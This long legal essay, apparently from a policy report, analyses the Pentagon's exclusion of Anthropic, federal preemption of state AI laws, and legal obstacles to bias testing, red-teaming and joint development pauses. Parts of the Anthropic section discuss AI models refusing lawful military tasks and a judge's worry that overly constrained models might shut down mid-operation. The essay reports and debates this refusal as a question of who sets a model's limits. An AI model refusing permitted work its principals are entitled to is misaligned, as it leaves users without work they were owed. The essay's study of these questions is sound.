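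The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to require no bad motive, so the company's good intentions don't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, so it can cause the model to refuse a task that the Department wants done. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

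Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. Openly stating contract terms is neither. That seems the better reading. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading almost any of them could count as a supply chain risk, and the Secretary would decide which to exclude. Anthropic also points to Lin's finding that it cannot alter a model already in use, but the majority reasonably answers that this is little evidence about the next version. The Department tests each new version before approving it, but testing can miss rare behaviour.

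The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its views on AI regulation. Lin had more direct evidence of hostility to the company's speech because she was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. Her finding of retaliation is convincing for those orders but less so for the exclusion under the 2018 law, since the Department might have wanted to stop relying on Claude even if the negotiations had stayed private.

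Both rulings stand for now, so the government-wide ban and the order to contractors are blocked, but the Department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

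### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier's terms could rule out a lawful military operation, private companies would share control of the armed forces, and another supplier might impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, adds that a military that depends on a supplier's model cannot plan properly if it is unsure which lawful tasks the model will perform. Michael told the court that Anthropic had proposed, in one meeting, that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. If Anthropic did propose this, it was a bad idea for a military operation.

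The reply is that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is silent or the Department writes the rules itself. Surveillance is an example of the first problem. Since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators have generally needed a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a carrier. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought location data from brokers and did not think it needed a warrant. AI makes such data far more revealing because it can combine records about millions of people, more than any team of analysts could read.

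Autonomous weapons show the second problem. The main American rule on them has long been a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because the directive is internal policy, the Department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" would then permit whatever the new version allowed. Anthropic's objection to this use was also partly about whether its product worked, which a manufacturer is often well placed to judge.

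Suppliers have filled such gaps before. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it would not sell face-matching software to American police departments until a national law governed its use. But one company's refusal achieves little when buyers can turn to its competitors, as the police still could. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. Contract terms are also poor protection because the public rarely sees them, the parties can change them, and in Anthropic's case nobody outside the Department could tell whether it was obeying them.

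The government is right that it need not accept a supplier's terms, and Anthropic never disputed this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, pointed out that the government can drop a vendor through ordinary procurement law. The democratic argument therefore justifies choosing a different model, but not labelling the company a security threat for declining the terms. The next supplier may drop a safety limit it believes in for fear of being labelled the same way, as Henderson warned. CCIA, an industry association, made a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

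Congress is better suited than the supplier or the Secretary to decide the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it set those limits by statute, an "any lawful use" term would bring them into every contract that contained it, and suppliers would not have to insist on them.

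## When does federal law displace state AI safety rules?

Most American AI safety laws are state laws, and federal law can displace them through preemption, which rests on the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The presumptions that favour later and more specific laws do not apply to preemption, so a federal statute from 1996 can override a state AI law from 2024.

### The three forms of preemption

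- *Express preemption.* Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, bars liability under any state law "that is inconsistent with this section", and a federal judge has used it against a California law on AI deepfakes.
- *Field preemption.* Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, even for rules that agree with the federal ones. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. A state law requiring a human operator to approve every action of an AI system that cools a reactor would therefore probably fail. AI safety in general is not such a field, since Congress has barely regulated it.
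- *Conflict preemption.* A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal objective, as the airbag suit did in *Geier*. Suppose a federal statute ordered developers to keep a theft of model weights secret during the investigation, and a state ordered them to announce it within 15 days. The state's deadline would give way.

Even where federal law occupies an entire field, state laws that affect that field only indirectly can survive. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant sued her employer under state law, alleging that it had retaliated against her for reporting safety violations. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit continue because it affected nuclear safety too indirectly for federal law to displace it. A state law protecting AI engineers who report dangers would have a good chance of surviving for the same reason,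 even in a heavily regulated industry.

### Section 230 and California's deepfake law

Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. In 2024 California passed AB 2655, which required platforms with at least a million users in the state to remove or label certain realistic fakes of candidates, election officials and elected officials, let users report such material, and answer each report within 36 hours. Affected candidates and officials could sue if they disagreed with the answer, and so could government lawyers.

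X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social network, and the video site Rumble challenged the law, as did Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez ruled for the two platforms on 5 August 2025 and gave his reasons orally. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes those reasons in detail from X Corp.'s side.

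Section 230(c)(1) bars a state-law claim that treats an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Nobody disputed that X and Rumble are online services, or that their users provide the posts. Mendez held that all three of AB 2655's duties treated the platforms as publishers. Deciding whether to take down a post is a publisher's function, and adding a label resembles editing because it changes how the post appears. The reporting system existed only to trigger removal and labelling.

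Mendez also found that the reporting system conflicted with Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects services that give users technical tools for restricting objectionable material. California would have sued platforms whose tools it thought inadequate. "No parts of A.B. 2655 can be salvaged," he said, according to Courthouse News.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, protects only X and Rumble. But California then agreed with the other challengers not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 protects, so the state can enforce it against almost no one.

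In January 2026 California asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The appeal was still pending when X filed its brief in March. California makes three arguments:

- *No editorial choice.* Platforms had to remove whatever met the definition, so the state was not judging their decisions as publishers. X answers that a law dictating a publishing decision still imposes liability for that decision.
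- *No monitoring.* Platforms could wait for reports and did not have to search for fakes. X answers that Section 230 covers removal as well as monitoring, and that one section did require platforms to find copies of material already reported.
- *An ordinary legal duty.* Platforms would face penalties for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. X answers that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so Section 230 would never apply to one.

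X has the stronger position on all three arguments under the Ninth Circuit's earlier rulings. The third argument against X is the weakest, because accepting it would leave very little of Section 230.

Minnesota regulates the same fakes differently. Its law makes it a crime to share an election deepfake within 90 days of a vote if the person knew it was fake and meant to harm a candidate or influence the result. The law applies to the person who shares the fake, whereas California's made platforms answer for other people's posts. Judge Laura Provinzino threw out X's claim that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X's free-speech claim remained, and free speech is a serious obstacle. On 29 August 2025, Mendez struck down AB 2839, a companion California law that applied to people who distribute election deepfakes.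 He held that it violated the First Amendment in a separate opinion also called *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Section 230 is less likely to displace state laws about AI developers than state laws about platforms. It covers information that someone else provided, whereas a chatbot generates its answers itself. Courts haven't settled the point, but a developer would have trouble arguing that its model's output is information from a third party.

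In an August 2026 case against Meta, the Ninth Circuit also narrowed Section 230's protection, treating it as a shield against liability but not against being sued. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the judges dismissed the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought" as redundant. EFF's reading fits the text better. If the ruling stands, a platform may have to defend a state lawsuit to the end before it can appeal on Section 230 grounds.

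### Medical device law

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 limit state AI rules by barring states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a patient whose catheter had burst in his artery could not sue over its design under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that particular device after a detailed review. The Court treated a duty under tort law as a state "requirement", just as it would a statute.

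Suppose a state requires every AI diagnostic tool to pass a test for racial bias. For a tool that went through full FDA approval, the test would be an additional requirement, and federal law would displace it. But most AI diagnostic tools reach the market through a lighter review, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state lawsuits over such a device because the FDA had set no specific requirements for its design. So the state's bias test would often apply to these tools, unless the FDA had written specific rules for that type of software.

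Federal law displaces the state's test where a federal agency has done comparable work and mostly leaves it alone where none has, which is sensible. Most attempts at new preemption since 2025 have not made displacement depend on comparable federal work.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The bill set no federal safety duties to replace those laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). Congress also declined to put similar language into the annual defence bill, and the administration then turned to an executive order (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026).

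President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 11 December 2025, made a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" the policy of the United States. But a policy that Congress has not enacted can't displace a state statute, so each step in the order depends on some other legal authority.

| Step in the order | What it needs before a state law gives way |
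| --- | --- |
| A Justice Department task force sues states over their AI laws | A federal statute, a valid regulation or a constitutional rule that the state law breaks |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal force over states |
| Agencies deny some broadband money and other grants to states with such laws | Permission from Congress to attach the condition; even then, a state may keep its law and lose the money |
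| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models | A statute giving the commission power over AI models, which its communications law does not mention |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its own statute displaces state AI laws | A court that agrees |

State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies. Trump's executive order requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", and the ruling on sanctuary cities shows that presidents can't withhold grants over conditions that Congress never authorised.

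The FTC made the most ambitious use of an older statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement under which it would pursue companies that distort their models' output toward undisclosed goals (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) argued that a state law forcing such distortion is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was Colorado's AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination that Colorado has since revised.

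One argument for displacing state law is that requiring a developer to adjust its model so that the output does not disadvantage protected groups makes the output less accurate. Consumers expect accuracy, so selling the adjusted model would deceive them, and the company couldn't obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception.

Two steps in the FTC's argument look weak. First, adjusting a model to remove a bias can make it more accurate, for instance if it learned from skewed data. Second, Section 5 prohibits deception, so a company that tells its customers about the adjustment can usually obey both laws. The FTC seems to concede this by focusing on undisclosed goals. EFF (2026) told the agency that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging which outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. Courts also give little weight to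 agencies' claims that federal law displaces state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's view that its drug labelling rules displaced state lawsuits.

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). Five months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money from one over an AI law, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The department has instead supported private challengers. The task force first appeared in court by joining a suit that xAI had brought against Colorado in April, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor.

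In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department objected that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts is broader than the federal one and would cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. That breadth may be a drafting flaw, but it isn't enough to show preemption, because a state law can cover more conduct than a federal law unless Congress meant to protect the extra conduct.

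On 4 September, a district judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). A federal appeals court also paused the ban at one point, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

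### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would impose federal duties in place of the displaced laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, using the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

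A document from Trahan's office listed the laws the draft would affect. California would lose its requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of a law on watermarks. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

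The draft's line between development and deployment would make it unclear whether SB 53 is displaced. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk reports when they deploy a new model and to send the state summaries that cover internal use. California could argue that these requirements regulate deployment and use, which the draft leaves alone. Trahan's document takes the opposite view, but courts interpret the enacted statute, not its sponsors' explanations, as *TVA v. Hill* shows. Congress should therefore name SB 53 in the statute if it wants to displace it.

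The draft would suspend state laws for three years rather than repeal them, so those laws would presumably become enforceable again afterward. Developers would have to go back to following state rules that nobody had updated in the meantime.

The Senate draft goes further on safety. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a September Reuters report, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who led the talks, had published no text, so outsiders could not tell which laws it would override.

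Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced. President Trump can veto what the Democrats pass, and they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Preemption doesn't divide the parties neatly. Nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium, while Trahan and Klobuchar, both Democrats, were willing to discuss overriding state laws in exchange for federal duties. Such a bargain seems more likely than another moratorium without federal duties, but until one passes, only older federal statutes and the Constitution can displace state AI laws.

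These proposals would have little effect on the police force in the running example if it is in an American state. The December order told officials not to propose displacing state laws on a government's own purchase and use of AI, and the House draft does not cover state laws on the use of AI. Neither would displace a state rule requiring human review of face matches.

### What is a "generally applicable" law?

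Most preemption proposals make an exception for "generally applicable" laws, so that fraud law, for example, still applies to a company that commits fraud with a chatbot. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds that experts agree on very little about the phrase beyond the basic definition that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 does not meet that definition because it specifically regulates AI developers.

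Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, describes two kinds of law that are harder to assess. The first never mentions AI but plainly responds to it. For example, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 forbids copying an artist's voice with any technology, but the legislature passed it because AI had made copying easy. The second kind predates AI but happens to burden it more than other technologies. Bullock found no cases that help much with either kind, and expects courts to disagree.

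The exception for generally applicable state laws can be hard to apply in product liability cases. Suppose a federal statute displaces all state AI laws except generally applicable ones. An AI health app recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine, a user dies, and the family sues the developer under state product liability law.

| State rule behind the suit | Does it fit the exception? |
| --- | --- |
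| The traditional rule that a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective design | Yes, on the basic definition, because it covers ladders and software alike |
| A court decision that an AI app counts as a "product" | Probably, though the developer would argue that the court had made a new rule for AI |
| A statute that presumes a defect whenever the maker cannot explain how its product reached a result | Unclear, because it doesn't mention AI but would affect little else |
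| A statute that makes AI developers liable without proof of a defect | No, because it singles out AI |

The issue in the second row is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot after a 14-year-old user died. Courts have traditionally doubted that software is a product, so each such ruling can be read as applying an old rule to new facts or as creating a new rule for AI.

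Federal law could displace even the defect claim in the first row. To win, the family would usually have to show that a safer design was available, such as a model trained to refuse dosage questions. A verdict for the family would in effect set a rule for how developers train their models, and *Riegel* treats a tort duty as a state requirement. The developer could concede that defect law is general and still argue that applying it here regulates AI.

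The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement on grounds that apply to any contract. California courts had used the state's general doctrine against grossly unfair contracts to strike down clauses banning class actions in arbitration. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the federal Act displaced the doctrine when courts applied it in that way. If judges read an AI statute similarly, a general state law would remain valid, but courts could not apply it in the cases where it matters.

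Congress could reduce the uncertainty by wording the exception more clearly. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 spared a general law's requirements only if they applied in the same way to non-AI systems with comparable functions, so litigants would have argued over which systems are comparable to a chatbot. Congress could instead preserve state tort, contract, consumer protection and civil rights law by name, "including as applied to artificial intelligence". Lawyers would still litigate borderline cases, but the family's suit would no longer depend on the meaning of "general".

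### How SB 53 deals with federal and local law

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This provision adds almost nothing, since the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect. The clause that allows courts to sever invalid parts matters more. For example, if a federal statute displaced SB 53's duty to publish frameworks, the state law's whistleblower protections could survive. In contrast, Judge Mendez found that Section 230 preempted all of AB 2655.

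SB 53 also bars cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies have their headquarters, therefore can't add its own audit requirement for these risks. Older ordinances and general ones, such as the city's ban on police face matching, remain in force. California protects companies from differing city rules while defending its own right to differ from other states, though it does replace the city rules with its own.

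For incident reports, SB 53 offers a way to satisfy the state by meeting a federal standard:

1. The California Office of Emergency Services finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. The office may adopt a regulation that designates the federal document.
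3. A developer declares to the office that it will follow the designated standard.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short, it violates the California Act.
5. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

This is one of the better deemed-compliance clauses in any AI law. A public body must find a federal rule equivalent before a company can rely on it, and must revise that finding if the rule weakens. A voluntary federal guideline becomes enforceable against any developer that chooses to follow it. The clause also makes conflict preemption less likely, because a developer with a federal reporting duty can satisfy both governments with one report.

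The route covers only incident reports, so companies must still publish a framework and summarise internal risks whatever the federal government does. The designated standard need not require any report to California, so the state, unlike New York, might not learn of incidents involving its own companies. A federal document must contain reporting standards to qualify, so the voluntary pre-release reviews of new frontier models under President Trump's June 2026 order would not be enough by themselves.

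### One national rule or many state rules?

The White House argues that fifty different regimes are hardest on start-ups, that some states push ideology into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. It also argues that state rules handicap the United States in its race with China. The burden on start-ups is real for some subjects, such as chatbots for children, where states have passed a variety of laws and a small company with users in every state has to read all of them.

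It is much less true of frontier safety, where the main duties fall on large companies that can afford to file two incident reports, and where New York's law closely follows California's.

Security is a stronger argument for a national rule than cost. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people in every state, including states whose legislatures have done nothing, and California can't send inspectors to a laboratory in Texas. Only the federal government can share classified intelligence about such threats or, as the Senate draft proposes, stop a release nationwide.

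Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the House draft's preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor into a ceiling (Roll Call). States have also improved on one another's laws. In 2026 Illinois legislators adopted the independent audits that California had dropped, in a frontier safety bill that drew nearly unanimous support. Trahan's office then listed auditing among the standards it wanted to set nationally. A ten-year ban on state AI rules from 2025 would have prevented this.

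Congress could set a national rule that imposes minimum duties on every frontier developer and lets states add to them, as *Williamson* allowed for seat belts. If Congress does want uniformity, a good test is the one proposed by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium failed this test completely. The House draft comes closer, but it would stop states from responding to new dangers in model development for three years, a long time in this field.

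## Which older laws forbid work that AI safety needs?

Some older laws make safety work illegal. Privacy law restricts the data a company needs to check its model for racial bias. Criminal law can punish a tester whose model produces an image of child abuse. Competition law may forbid rival laboratories from agreeing to slow down AI development. A paramountcy clause, which would let the AI safety rules override these laws, would be a poor remedy because each law protects people who would be worse off without it. Legislators have mostly written or proposed narrow exceptions instead.

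### Sensitive data for bias tests

To check whether a hiring tool marks down ethnic-minority applicants, its developer has to compare the scores of different ethnic groups, so it needs to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as race, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a test for bias against women faces fewer obstacles. Explicit consent is the obvious exception, but it works badly in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse, and those who do refuse may differ from those who agree, which would distort the test.

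Article 10 of the EU AI Act made the problem more pressing by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to look for harmful biases and correct them. The Act originally permitted only those providers to use sensitive data for this purpose. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines that first version and the underlying clash between non-discrimination and data protection law. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The European Parliament and the Council made this change in July 2026 by replacing the old rule with Article 4a.

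Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only "exceptionally", where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if the company meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
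3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

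The GDPR lets EU law authorise the use of sensitive data for reasons of "substantial public interest", so Article 4a does not override it. The preamble to the 2026 regulation uses those words to describe bias detection. A company must still obey the rest of the GDPR, for example by telling people how it uses their data. The AI Act also has a clause that preserves data protection law, but that clause is "without prejudice to" Article 4a, so it does not cancel the permission to use sensitive data.

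The fourth condition is the most awkward for safety. An outside auditor is an "other party", so a company that relies on Article 4a apparently can't hand over the data for an independent check. It could run the auditor's test on its own computers and share only the totals, but then the auditor has to trust the company's labels. The fifth condition creates a similar problem, because once the company has deleted the data, nobody can rerun the test to see whether the correction worked as well as the company reported. Both conditions are sensible, since a leaked list of job applicants by race or illness could do more harm than the bias.

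| Who | May use sensitive data to test for bias? | Must test for bias? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, under Article 10, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | Yes | Article 4a creates no duty |
| Independent researcher | Article 4a does not apply, so the researcher needs another exception | No |

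For everyone in the second and third rows, Article 4a expressly permits bias checks without requiring them. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and shuts out certain groups. A city that uses such software may now check it for bias, but does not have to unless another law requires it. In *Bridges*, British equality law did require the police to check for bias. The permission is useful because it removes an excuse for not checking, but only a duty like the British one makes a reluctant organisation check.

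Moving the rule also made it take effect earlier. The old permission would have started only when Article 10 does, but Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies, so providers can test now and correct their systems before the duty starts.

The permission in Article 4a has a gap that the drafters may not have intended. Article 2(2) lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 4a is not among them. So when machinery moved to Section B, the maker of the camera above the metal press no longer had to check whether it works less well on dark skin, and could no longer rely on Article 4a to use workers' racial data for that check. The maker could probably test with anonymous photographs of hands, but if it needed data about identifiable workers, it would have to find another exception in the GDPR.

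### Testing for illegal images of children

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system made for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

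A provider can hardly demonstrate this without trying to defeat its own safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Testers risk breaking the law only if the safeguards fail, because they may then have created an image that it is a crime to make or possess.

The EU's ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from a 2011 directive that requires member states to punish offences involving such material when someone commits them "without right", which leaves room for police officers to handle evidence. The preamble to the 2026 regulation adds that the defence includes legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with the ban.

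This gives testers limited protection. A preamble guides how EU law is interpreted, but it can't create a defence to a national crime, and the same preamble confirms that the ban does not prevent prosecution under other law. The 2011 directive lets governments provide a defence for material with a scientific or similar purpose, but doesn't require them to. A developer could therefore comply with the AI Act by running a test in one member state and commit a crime by running the same test in another. Member states could fix this by writing the red-teaming defence into their criminal codes.

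The companion ban on sexual images of real, identifiable adults without their consent has no such clause, but it has less need for one because testers can work with consenting volunteers or invented people.

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, and the exceptions for making one mainly serve police, courts and intelligence agencies. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers give AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, advance authorisation to test models. Safeguards would cover the security of the material and the wellbeing of the testers. Testers would know before starting whether their work was lawful, and the government would know who was doing it.

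American federal law gives testers much less protection. One defence to a possession charge covers a person who had fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. Congress wrote it for people who come across such material, and a systematic testing programme would soon exceed the limit. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to screen training data for abuse images, which is a different task from testing a finished model. Prosecutors would probably choose not to charge a developer for such testing, but its lawyers may still advise against it.

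### When competitors agree to slow down

Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why American antitrust (competition) law might forbid such a deal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning they consider no justification. The classic examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause by AI developers is, in form, an agreement to limit output.

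A pause could fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry may not agree to restrict it as too dangerous. AI developers who pause together would make much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

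The risk depends on the design. Felstead applies the test to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

- *Voluntary pauses.* Each company decides for itself under public pressure. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the legal risk is low, but each company can also carry on.
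- *A shared auditor.* Each company signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- *A formal agreement.* The companies bind themselves to pause. This is the version most likely to be illegal *per se*.

The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement under antitrust law. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

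EU law is a little more permissive. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, pass a fair share of the benefit to consumers, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exemption to let the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe agree to stop producing the least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A joint slowdown would hold back technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did, but its aim would be to prevent harm to society, like that of the washing-machine agreement.

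### How much safety work is at risk?

Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation on safety antitrust law already allows. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more collective safety work than the debate suggests. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes unnamed antitrust experts. Most of them oppose a special exemption, and several think the rule of reason can already separate genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. One replied that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

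Much of this disagreement disappears when different kinds of cooperation are considered separately. Companies that tell one another about a new way to bypass safeguards, or develop a common test, do not reduce anyone's output, so this cooperation should usually be lawful under the rule of reason. Felstead's caution does seem right for binding promises not to release a product. Legal uncertainty may still deter the low-risk cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American companies are not working together even to stop foreign laboratories from copying their models' abilities.

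On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

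The claim looks hard to prove. Four executives endorsed an idea in public, which falls short of promising one another to delay anything, and subscribers would have to show that they lost money. But the complaint shows why lawyers worry. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that it includes Amodei's statement that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and the reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. A company that asks for legal protection therefore risks giving plaintiffs an admission that it needs it.

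### The exemptions proposed in 2026

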